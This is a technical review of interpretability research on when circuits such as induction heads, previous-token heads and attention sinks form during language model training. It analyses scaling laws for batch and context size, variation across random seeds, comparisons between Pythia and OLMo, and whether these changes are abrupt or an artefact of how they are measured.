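The point in training when a Pythia circuit forms can be given in update steps or in tokens. For induction heads, it is step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The two measures are interchangeable only because every Pythia model uses the same batch size and context length (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), so the suite can't show whether the number of steps or the number of tokens determines when a circuit forms.

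A circuit may need a certain amount of text to form, or a certain number of weight updates, however much text goes into each. Doubling the batch size would distinguish these possibilities. If the amount of text determines the timing, the circuit should form after the same number of tokens and half as many steps. If the number of updates does, it should form after the same number of steps and twice as many tokens.

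Within Pythia, this makes no difference to comparisons between sizes. It matters when batch size varies, and developers usually train small models with smaller batches. OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe, which Biderman and colleagues use for comparison, would give a 70M model a batch of 128 sequences. A suite that followed the usual practice would confound the effects of model size and batch size.

The early v0 release of Pythia has no checkpoints from the period when induction heads form, because EleutherAI only began saving checkpoints before step 1,000 when it retrained the suite. Otherwise, v0 might have served as an accidental experiment on batch size, since three of its model sizes were trained with batches twice as large as the rest.

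### Varying the batch and the context

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on one billion tokens of English web text. For the two-layer 50M model, they varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, then the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. They trained the two larger models in seven configurations each. Each run has 30 checkpoints, the first at 250,000 tokens, with closer spacing early in training.

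Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected lines to the best head's prefix-matching score in each run. They dated the induction heads by the point where the first two lines meet, which is where the score begins to rise. The fit also gives the slope of the rise. If a change in the training setup alters the date, they call the effect "shifting", and if it alters the slope, they call it "slanting".

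Each increase in batch size made the heads form after fewer steps, but the steepness of the rise in their scores showed no consistent trend. With longer contexts, the heads formed after fewer steps and their scores rose more steeply. Varying only the share of passages with repeated word pairs changed how steeply the scores rose but had no significant effect on when the heads formed.

Induction heads don't form at contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, seemingly because of the nature of ordinary text rather than a limit of transformers. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learn induction with a context of four tokens when trained on artificial data.

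With larger batches and longer contexts, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. With a batch of 16 and a context of 64, they formed after about 20,300 steps and 21 million tokens. With a batch of 512 and a context of 1,024, they formed after about 810 steps and 426 million tokens. The second setup took a twenty-fifth as many steps but 20 times as many tokens, so induction heads don't form at a fixed number of steps or tokens.

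### A law for the date

To turn these results into a formula, Aoyama and colleagues added six Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and left out the three context sizes at which no heads formed. That gave them 35 models. They assumed that the number of steps U depends on batch size B, context size C and model size M through powers, which becomes a straight-line relationship after taking logarithms:

ln U = α + β ln B + γ ln C + θ ln M

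An ordinary least-squares regression put θ very close to zero, so they dropped model size and fitted the rest again:

ln U = 13.263 − 0.3689 ln B − 0.6155 ln C

Undoing the logarithms gives the law, here with the exponents rounded:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each step processes B × C tokens, so multiplying both sides by B × C gives the number of tokens N:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The exponent of B in the formula for steps would be 0 if timing depended only on the number of weight updates, and −1 if it depended only on the amount of text. The fitted exponent for batch size is −0.37, somewhat closer to a fixed number of steps, while the exponent for context size is −0.62, somewhat closer to a fixed amount of text. Adding text by lengthening the sequences therefore saves more steps than adding the same amount as extra sequences.

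For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. With the unrounded coefficients, e^13.263 is about 575,500, B^0.3689 is about 12.9 and C^0.6155 is about 109.2:

U ≈ 575,500 / (12.9 × 109.2) ≈ 409 steps

N ≈ 409 × 2,097,152 ≈ 0.86 billion tokens

The same calculation for other settings shows how much the date could move without any change in the model:

| Batch (sequences) | Context (tokens) | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
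|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 409 | 0.86 billion |
| 512 | 2,048 | 528 | 0.55 billion |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 626 | 0.66 billion |
| 2,048 (three sizes in Pythia v0) | 2,048 | 317 | 1.33 billion |
| 128 (GPT-3 recipe for a 70M model) | 2,048 | 880 | 0.23 billion |

Suppose a developer trained a 70M model with 128 sequences per batch and a 6.9B model with 1,024. Under this law, the large model would need 3.7 times as much text to form induction heads, but fewer than half as many steps. Researchers could report that large models form the circuit later if they counted tokens, or sooner if they counted steps, but both differences would come entirely from the batch size.

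The balance between steps and text also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same formula to three others: logit attribution, and the accuracy and average rank with which the model continues a repeated random sequence. For Pythia, the four fits give:

| Measure | Exponent of batch size | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the right token | −0.49 | 324 | 0.68 billion |
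| Prefix-matching score | −0.37 | 409 | 0.86 billion |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | 425 | 0.89 billion |
| Accuracy | −0.59 | 451 | 0.95 billion |

Accuracy comes last, as expected, because it misses early improvements. Its exponent is also on the other side of −0.5, so for accuracy the amount of text predicts the timing slightly better than the number of steps does. The average rank may come first because it can improve before the model does real induction. For example, a head that promotes any word already in the context would move the right token up the ranking.

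### How well the law fits

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates how well the law fits, because the observed number of tokens is the observed number of steps multiplied by B and C, and the prediction also contains B and C. Some of the agreement is therefore guaranteed.

It is fairer to test the law on models left out of the fit. Aoyama and colleagues split the 35 models into five groups, fitted the law to four groups and predicted the number of steps for the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The share of the variation in steps that the law explained (R²) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, which is still good for a formula with three fitted numbers. But six of the models are Pythia models with identical settings, so leaving out one or two of them doesn't test whether the law could have predicted Pythia from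 the GPT-2 runs alone.

Six configurations that they trained with three random seeds each provide a closer look. The observed figures below are averages over the seeds, converted from logarithms:

| Batch | Context | Observed steps | Observed tokens | Steps predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,820 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,900 |
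| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 1,350 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 810 |

The seeds agree closely, so most of the differences between the observed and predicted steps are not random variation between runs. A single power of B can't describe the effect of batch size across the whole range. Increasing the batch from 16 to 128 cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.3, where the law predicts 2.2, but increasing it from 128 to 512 cut the number by a factor of only 1.2, where the law predicts 1.7.

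A plausible explanation for this flattening is that each update follows an average over the batch, which becomes less noisy as the batch grows. More text per step makes each step considerably more useful while the noise is large but adds little once it is small, and the circuit still needs some minimum number of steps. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches mostly waste text. In their runs with a context of 1,024, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes, although the heads kept forming in fewer steps.

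However, the flattening with batch size depends partly on interpolation. After the first 100 million tokens, the checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart, which is 763 steps at a batch size of 128. The observed 970 steps and the predicted 1,350 both fall between the same two checkpoints.

The evidence that the effect of context size also levels off is firmer. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have reduced the number of steps by 35%, but it reduced them by only 11%. The circuit formed at 94 million tokens instead of the predicted 62 million, a gap about three times the 10-million-token spacing between checkpoints in this range.

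At still longer contexts, the effect may reverse. In runs with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads formed later as the context grew. They suggest that a longer context gives an induction head more positions to search, which makes the right one harder to find. They don't yet know whether this explanation is correct or whether the reversal would appear in other settings.

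Pythia's batch is twice the largest in the GPT-2 runs, and its context equals the longest one used in the fit, so the law is least reliable for settings like Pythia's. Coefficients fitted only to the six configurations above give about 327 steps for Pythia instead of 409. If Pythia's batch is already past the point where more text per step helps, halving it would leave the number of steps almost unchanged, and the heads would form at about 0.43 billion tokens rather than the 0.55 billion that the law predicts. With batches as large as Pythia's, "the same time" is probably closer to the same number of steps than to the same amount of text.

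### Whether model size drops out

The law leaves out model size because there was no evidence in the regression that size matters. When size was included, its exponent θ was −0.003, which would mean that a model 100 times as large forms induction heads about 1% earlier. Including size also didn't improve the predictions for models left out of the fit, with an average R² of 0.85 either way.

Aoyama and colleagues' data don't rule out an effect of model size on the date, although the researchers conclude that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about −0.13 to 0.125, so a hundredfold increase in size, roughly the step from Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, could multiply the date by anything from about 0.55 (100^−0.13) to 1.8 (100^0.125).

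This limit is still much tighter than the one for name-mover heads, whose range of dates could not exclude a square-root rule. Such a rule for induction heads would require an exponent of 0.5 and a tenfold delay over the same range of sizes, which is far outside the interval.

The limit is looser for one of the other measures. When Aoyama and colleagues dated the change by the average rank of the correct token, the exponent for size was 0.13, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.33. The effect is not significant, but at the upper end of the interval the larger model would take 4.5 times as many steps.

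There are also reasons to think that the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest:

- The regression treats each date as exact, but the Pythia dates depend on a curve with checkpoints only at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 in the relevant period.
- Every model above 350M is a Pythia model, so the evidence about large models comes from one suite with one batch size and one context size. In that suite the learning rate also falls as size increases, whereas the GPT-2 models all used the same one.
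- A single exponent can only describe a steady trend. It would miss a pattern like the one in the indirect object task, where medium-sized models learned faster than both smaller and larger ones.

Aoyama and colleagues also write that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but the models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 140, or just over two orders of magnitude.

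The law also covers only induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier found that batch size similarly shifts when grammatical attention patterns appear, so the timing of other circuits may well depend on it too. No one has fitted such a law to name-mover heads or function vector heads. In Pythia, these form at 2 to 8 billion tokens and about 34 billion tokens, respectively, but those figures are for a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, and there is no tested way to convert them to other settings.

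### Reconciling the dates for induction heads

The published dates for induction heads in models of ordinary size range from 0.9 to 5 billion tokens. They refer to different things:

| Models | Date in tokens | Approximate steps | What the date marks | Checkpoints near the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, fitted law | 0.9 billion | 409 | The start of the rise in the best head's score | 0.5, 1.1 and 2.1 billion |
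| Pythia, greater-than circuit | soon after 2 billion | 1,000 or more | Induction heads present in the circuit | 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion |
| Anthropic's small models | 1 to 3 billion | 950 to 2,900 | The whole phase change | every 0.05 billion |
| Anthropic's main window | 2.5 to 5 billion | 2,400 to 4,800 | The rapid rise in the in-context learning score | 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion for most full-scale models |

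The two Pythia dates are compatible. A head whose score starts to rise at step 409 has had only about 100 steps to develop by the checkpoint at step 512, and the next checkpoint is at step 1,000. A researcher looking for clearly developed heads will therefore find them at step 1,000 or later, as Tigges and colleagues did. This fits Xu's measurements of Pythia-1B, where the induction pattern was still weak at step 512 and strong by step 1,000.

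The six Pythia models helped determine the law's coefficients, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the law. But it shows that "0.9 billion" and "2 billion" can describe the same heads in the same models. The first number is where the rise begins, and the second is the first checkpoint at which the heads are strong.

Anthropic's later dates are harder to explain. Part of the difference again comes from the criterion. Olsson and colleagues placed their window by how fast the in-context learning score changed, and that score measures the whole model's predictions instead of one head's attention. Their window also covers the whole period of rapid change, so it should end well after a knot that marks only the beginning of that period. The wide gaps between checkpoints in the full-scale models add further uncertainty.

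None of this explains why the phase change starts so late in the small Anthropic models, whose checkpoints are close together.

Differences in batch and context size make the puzzle worse. The Anthropic models process about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192 tokens, which works out at about 128 sequences per batch. For these values, the law predicts:

U = e^13.263 / (128^0.3689 × 8,192^0.6155) ≈ 375 steps

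N ≈ 375 × 1,048,576 ≈ 0.39 billion tokens

The law therefore predicts that induction heads will form in these models after less than half as much text as in Pythia. Instead, the phase change in the small models begins at about 2.5 times the predicted amount of text and ends at more than seven times the predicted amount. Measuring in steps rather than tokens doesn't remove the discrepancy, because these models also took more steps than the law predicts.

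One possible reason is the long context. It is 8,192 tokens, four times the longest context in the data the law is based on, and the benefit of longer contexts had already weakened by 2,048 tokens. If very long contexts make the right position harder to find, the heads could form much later than the law predicts.

Warm-up may also affect the timing. If the learning rate in Anthropic's small models rose steadily over their 1.5 billion tokens of warm-up, it had reached only about a quarter of its peak at 0.39 billion tokens, where the law places the start of the rise. The weights would have moved much less by then than in the same number of steps at the peak rate. In the GPT-2 models of Aoyama and colleagues, warm-up took only 1% of training, or about 10 million tokens, and ended before the induction heads formed. The law is based mainly on those runs and has no term for a warm-up that is still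 under way when the heads should appear.

The models also differ in their training text, vocabulary and how they represent position, and any of these could contribute to the delay. Retraining one of Anthropic's small models twice, once with a short warm-up and once with a context of 2,048 tokens and the same number of tokens per step, would show how much of the delay comes from the two most likely causes, warm-up length and context length.

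## Whether the dates hold in other training runs

Most of the dates for Pythia come from a single run of each model. These dates could depend on the random starting weights, the order of the training text, or the training recipe that all the Pythia models share. Repeated runs with the same recipe can test the first two, but testing the third requires models trained with other recipes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies look at one model, often at one checkpoint, so it is usually unknown whether the circuit would appear with another random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

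### Repeated runs of Pythia

PolyPythias adds repeat runs at five model sizes up to 410M, bringing the total to ten runs at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues shuffled the documents before joining them into training sequences, so the runs differ in the sequences themselves as well as in their order. At 160M, they also trained three runs that change only the text and three that change only the starting weights.

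Two of the results on complex circuits have held up across repeated runs: early in training, the 160M model prefers the wrong name, and the 410M model forms a head that carries grammatical number.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, made the broadest comparison for a single type of head. It covers previous-token heads in nine runs each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models. Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories and scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token:

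score(h) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the one before it, and n is the length of the sentence. In every run, the best head's score rises around step 1,000. One smooth curve fitted to all 36 runs explains 95% of the variation and puts the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000 (1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens).

The curves of two runs of the same size have an average correlation of 0.99. Correlation is a fairly strict test of timing here, because 12 of Trott's 16 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or earlier. If the curves were simple jumps, moving one of them by a single checkpoint would lower the correlation to below 0.9. But the standard deviation of these correlations is 0.04, so a few pairs must match less closely. Runs of different sizes have an average correlation of 0.95.

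Trott also found that larger models start slightly earlier, rise more steeply and reach higher scores. The regression slope for the start is −0.18 per tenfold increase in size. If the start is also on a base-10 log scale, the 410M model starts after a little over half as many steps as the 14M model. Part of this difference may come from how the start is measured. Trott dates it to when the best head's score begins to rise faster than a set rate, averaged over a range of rates, and a steeper curve will pass any such rate sooner. The 410M model also has 384 heads to pick the best from, compared with 24 in the 14M model.

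### The same time, but different heads

The layer where these heads form is much less predictable. In the 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads are in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same combination for heads that help a model interpret an ambiguous noun by attending to the word before it, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The ability developed along nearly the same course in every 14M run, but the layer containing the key heads varied. They describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of text, but the PolyPythias runs also differ in their text, which makes the agreement in timing more impressive. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise reports very regular curves for induction across four seeds of a small model.

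Even within one run, the heads that perform a function can change without interrupting it. Xu found that in Pythia-1B, only a third of the heads that appeared in either the first or the final set of induction heads appeared in both. A claim that circuits form at the same time in different runs is therefore about types of head, and a researcher who tracked one particular head by its layer and number would probably get a different answer.

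### Runs that fail

Only two of the 50 PolyPythias runs failed, both at 410M (seeds 3 and 4). Their training loss spiked, and they ended with unusually low accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for earlier signs by computing 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs pass through the states in order, while the two failed runs skip ahead and later return to earlier states. The failed runs begin to deviate long before their accuracy drops.

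If the ten 410M runs in the agreement study are the full PolyPythias set, they include the two that later failed, and the head that carries grammatical number would have formed at the usual time even in those two.

The states themselves should not be confused with circuits. The first change of state comes at these steps:

| Model | Average step | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | ±700 |
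| 31M | 7,000 | ±700 |
| 70M | 6,000 | ±600 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 0 |
| 410M, without the two failed runs | 18,000 | ±22,600 |

Van der Wal and colleagues place this change around step 1,000 and connect it with the formation of induction heads. Their figures fit that description only for the 160M model. At 410M, the change of state varies greatly between runs, although Trott's previous-token heads appear at nearly the same checkpoint in all of them. Statistics of the weights as a whole evidently reflect something other than the formation of early circuits.

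### Do the runs become more alike?

One might expect that as each run forms the same circuits, the models' predictions would become more similar. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the opposite happens at first. They took five runs at each PolyPythias size and measured how far apart the runs' predictions were with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the contexts of 4,662 tokens:

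| Update steps | Predictions of different runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Similar, because all are close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Quickly become more similar as they come to match word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Quickly become less similar as the models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Slowly become more similar again in larger models |

The boundaries are roughly the same at all five sizes, though the checkpoints near the last boundary are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so a twofold difference in its timing could go unnoticed. Size matters more after that, as the larger models grow similar faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they started. For rare words, predictions end up further apart than they were before training.

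Multiple-choice answers follow a similar course. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when answers are identical and 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts. Agreement peaks at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settles at about 0.5 by step 10,000. They suspect the early peak occurs because all the runs start out with the same wrong answers.

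The last boundary comes at about the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The timing is weak evidence for this, because learning-rate warm-up ends at around the same point. The researchers themselves warn that warm-up could affect the phases they identified.

The same problem limits any conclusion drawn from repeated Pythia runs. A new seed changes the starting weights and the text, but not the learning-rate schedule or the batch size. If the end of warm-up helped to trigger a circuit, the circuit would form at the same step in all ten runs. The end of warm-up can't be a universal trigger for induction heads, since they form after warm-up has ended in Aoyama and colleagues' GPT-2 runs. But measuring its effect in Pythia would require training models with a different schedule.

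### Induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE

Xu's study of three models with about a billion active parameters is the most direct test outside Pythia. Two, Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 MLPs and sends each token through only eight of them, so the model has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token.

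Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints of each model on 2,000 random sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a pair of tokens A B somewhere in random filler and ends with a second A. An induction head should then attend to B:

selectivity = attention to B / average attention to the other positions

A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. With about 254 other positions, a selectivity of 50 means that roughly a sixth of the head's attention goes to B. The test is hard because the pair occurs only once before the final A. At the end of training, the models predict B correctly in about 4% to 5% of the sequences.

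Xu dates the formation of the circuit by the first checkpoint with at least three such heads:

| | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per update step | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Last sampled checkpoint with fewer than three heads | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | none |
| First sampled checkpoint with three heads | 6.3 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |

The circuit appears to need three to four times as much text to form in the two newer models. OLMoE's figure is only an upper limit, set by the first released checkpoint, so the circuit may have formed there with less text.

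The figure for Pythia is also too late as a date for the first induction head. Xu took no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens for the main comparison, but Pythia-1B already has a strong induction head at 2.1 billion. (Xu's list of checkpoints also gives half the correct number of tokens for steps 8 and 64, which are really 16.8 and 134 million. No induction heads exist that early, so the error doesn't affect the comparison.)

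That leaves OLMo, which has sampled checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion tokens but doesn't reach three heads until 23 billion. Much of this delay comes from requiring three heads. OLMo's final circuit has only three induction heads, and by Xu's count one passes the threshold at 2 billion tokens, two at 10 billion, and all three only at the end of training, after 3 trillion. The third head at 23 billion tokens must therefore be one that later lost the pattern. This rule will give a late date for a model with few induction heads, even if its first one forms early.

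The date of OLMo's first induction head is uncertain, because Xu puts it at 2 billion tokens in one part of the paper and about 10 billion in another. The count that supports 2 billion may be unreliable, since it also has one of Pythia-1B's heads passing at 0.5 billion, which conflicts with the rest of the paper. Depending on which figure is right, OLMo's first induction head forms at about the same time as Pythia's or after up to ten times as many tokens.

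If there is a real delay, batch size is unlikely to be the cause. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists a context of 4,096 tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that makes 512 sequences per batch. The law of Aoyama and colleagues then predicts that the circuits form at about 0.7 billion tokens, slightly earlier than in Pythia. Learning-rate warm-up is a more plausible cause. The card lists 2,500 warm-up steps for a 7B model in the same series. If the 1B model used the same number, its learning rate was still rising until 5.2 billion tokens.

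The training text could also matter, but Xu's comparison can't isolate its effect because OLMo and OLMoE differ in both data and architecture. Ai2 trained OLMo 1B on version 1.7 of its Dolma corpus, while Ai2's *OLMoE* describes a new data mix for OLMoE that builds heavily on DataComp-Baseline. Xu treats both models as trained on the same corpus, a filtered collection of web text called DCLM, so that any difference between them would come from the architecture. Each model also differs from Pythia in several ways at once.

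Aoyama and colleagues tested how training data affects induction heads by training 60 small models on artificial text that kept the word-pair statistics of real English. They varied how often a token A recurred after an earlier pair A B, and how reliably B followed it again. Induction heads failed to form when either value was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. This shows that the text can determine whether the heads form at all, but not that two large English corpora differ enough to change when they form.

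### Attention sinks form later and less predictably

Xu also tracked attention sinks, counting a head as one if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30. The table gives the share of all heads that meet this threshold:

| Training tokens | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 10.9% | | |
| 20 to 23 billion | | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 billion | 46.1% | | |
| 104 to 117 billion | | 7.4% | 42.2% |
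| 264 to 300 billion | 57.8% | 70.3% | |
| 419 billion | | | 50.8% |
| End of training (OLMo and OLMoE) | | 80.9% | 75.8% |

Xu reports a 10- to 20-fold delay between induction heads and sinks in OLMo and OLMoE, but this compares an early stage of one process (three heads do induction) with a late stage of the other (half of all heads are sinks). The gaps between checkpoints also make the ratio uncertain. It could be anywhere from about 5 to 26 for OLMo, and it is at least 5 for OLMoE. Measured the same way, the ratio for Pythia-1B is at least 13, although Xu treats this model as a possible exception because a tenth of its heads are already sinks by 6 billion tokens. So in all three models, sinks keep spreading long after induction heads have formed.

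The sinks appear gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, their share rises from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in Xu's sample, but those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, so the rise could have been sudden or steady. The interval covers 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's entire training run. Xu's account of when the sinks start in OLMo is also inconsistent, since the text gives 10 billion tokens for the first sink while the tables show none at 52 billion.

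The differences in timing are too large for these problems to explain. Pythia-1B has attention sinks in a tenth of its heads by 6.3 billion tokens, while OLMo 1B doesn't reach that share until after 117 billion. Both are ordinary transformers of nearly the same size, but OLMo 1B takes at least eighteen times as many tokens. The training recipe and data affect the timing of attention sinks far more than researchers have found model size to affect the timing of induction heads.

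It is not clear why the training recipe matters so much. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that attention sinks disappeared when small models were trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of data instead of 5 billion. Changing the batch size did not affect whether sinks emerged, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it affects when they emerge.

A second study of Pythia suggests that size affects what kind of sink forms. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) followed the 410M and 160M models through 13 checkpoints. It measured how much each attention matrix could temporarily amplify a signal repeatedly passed through it. Heads that concentrate their attention come to suppress this amplification, and the suppression reaches half its final strength at 8.4 billion tokens. In 95% of the sink heads with this suppression,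 the sink pattern formed before the suppression or at the same checkpoint. In the smaller model, heads with strong suppression also concentrated their attention, but defining sinks by attention to the first token no longer identified them reliably. Counting only first-token sinks could therefore make small models appear to form sinks late or not at all, when their heads concentrate on other tokens.

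### Where to look for earlier checkpoints

Few other model suites have enough early checkpoints to date the earliest circuits. Liu and colleagues looked for models with relatively dense checkpoints and chose OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Crystal and Amber alongside Pythia. Their checkpoint spacing of 20 billion tokens is too coarse to date the earliest circuits, since Pythia forms its induction and name-mover heads well before 20 billion tokens. Five MultiBERT runs, which repeat BERT's training with different seeds, have 28 intermediate checkpoints each, but none in the first 20,000 steps.

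Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 checkpoints each. These runs could test whether the timing holds across seeds under a different training recipe, though only for two small sizes. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints, but the GPT-2 runs may have them too.

Testing more of OLMo 1B's checkpoints could also give a clearer answer. According to Ai2's model card, there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens, and Xu used only one of the nine between 2 and 23 billion. Running the same test on the other eight would show whether OLMo's induction heads form late or whether one weak head happened to cross the threshold at 23 billion.

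## Whether circuits form abruptly or gradually

Whether the formation of induction heads counts as sudden depends on what one compares its duration with. Most descriptions call it abrupt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still does so, citing the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues found. But that window contains about 2,400 update steps, each of which changes the weights only slightly. For other circuits, whether formation counts as sudden can also depend on how researchers measured it.

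### The width of the rise

Suppose that a score rises from one level to another during training. Let t₁₀ be the number of tokens at which it has completed 10% of the rise, and t₉₀ the number at which it has completed 90%. Then:

width = t₉₀ − t₁₀

A width in tokens is neither large nor small until one names a span to compare it with. For a rise from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the choice of span makes an enormous difference:

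| Span | Width as a share of the span |
|---|---|
| A run of 3 trillion tokens, as for OLMo 1B | 0.08% |
| A run of 300 billion tokens, as for Pythia | 0.8% |
| A run of 10 billion tokens | 25% |
| All the text processed by the end of the rise | 50% |
| All the text processed before the rise began | 100% |

Olsson and colleagues estimate that the window lasts perhaps 1% to 2% of training for their large models. That percentage depends on how long training continues after the circuit has formed, so training the same model for ten times as long would make the same heads appear to form ten times as abruptly.

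The ratio t₉₀/t₁₀ avoids this problem. A score that rose at a constant rate from the first step would need nine times as much text to complete 90% of its rise as to complete 10%. For induction heads, the ratio is about two in the main window and about three in Anthropic's small models, which changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens. These figures are approximate because Olsson and colleagues drew the main window around the fastest change in the in-context learning score rather than at 10% and 90% of its rise. But two or three is still well below nine, so by this standard induction heads form abruptly, though less so than "under 1% of training" suggests.

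The ratio can also mislead, because it makes late changes look more abrupt. A rise from 100 to 150 billion tokens has a ratio of only 1.5, but it takes twenty times as much text as the induction-head window. It is best to give both the width and the ratio.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

A score can jump while the model itself improves steadily. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about model size. They concluded that the scoring rule accounted for many reports of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had.

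Take a task whose answer is L tokens long, such as adding two large numbers, and suppose that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. One can score it by how often the whole answer is right, or by how many tokens are wrong:

accuracy ≈ p^L

expected wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, equal improvements in p give:

| p | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
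|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because with 100 questions, a true accuracy of 0.03% will almost always be measured as zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on models of the GPT-3 family, which seemed to acquire multiplication and addition suddenly as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also created a jump in the scores of networks that reconstruct images, by counting only the images whose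 error fell below a cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some jumps are real, and later work has found some that survive a change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Accuracy and two continuous scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds and found that, even under a continuous score, they fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps can miss obvious ones. For example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not reach its threshold.

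The choice of horizontal axis can also mislead. A linear axis squeezes early changes into a near-vertical line. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same width, whether it covers 2 billion tokens or 100 billion. Plotting a score against the loss, as the 2024 study did, can also make a change look more abrupt, because the loss falls slowly late in training, so a long stretch of text takes up little of the axis.

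Widely spaced checkpoints have a similar effect. A line drawn between two of them can look steep whether the score changed abruptly or gradually, so the checkpoints give only an upper limit on how long the change took.

### Induction heads under continuous scores

The argument about scoring rules does not explain the jump in induction heads, because the jump appears in two scores that have no threshold. The prefix-matching score is an average of attention weights, so a head that puts half its attention in the right place gets half the full score. The in-context learning score is the difference between two average losses.

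Aoyama and colleagues compared four scores in a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. Prefix matching, logit attribution and the average rank of the right token all changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy, the only all-or-nothing score of the four, changed slightly later. In this model, the choice of score slightly affected the measured timing, but all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the abrupt change.

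A continuous score can still distort, however. Attention weights come out of a softmax, which turns steady growth in the underlying scores into an S-shaped curve. Suppose that a head chooses among 75 positions, and that the right one has an advantage of x over all the others before the softmax. Its attention weight is then

weight = e^x / (e^x + 74)

This reaches 10% at x ≈ 2.1 and 90% at x ≈ 6.5. If x grew at a constant rate from the start of training, t₉₀ would be about three times t₁₀. So the softmax could explain a fair part of the S-shape in a prefix-matching curve. It can't explain the simultaneous jump in the in-context learning score, which measures the model's predictions rather than its attention.

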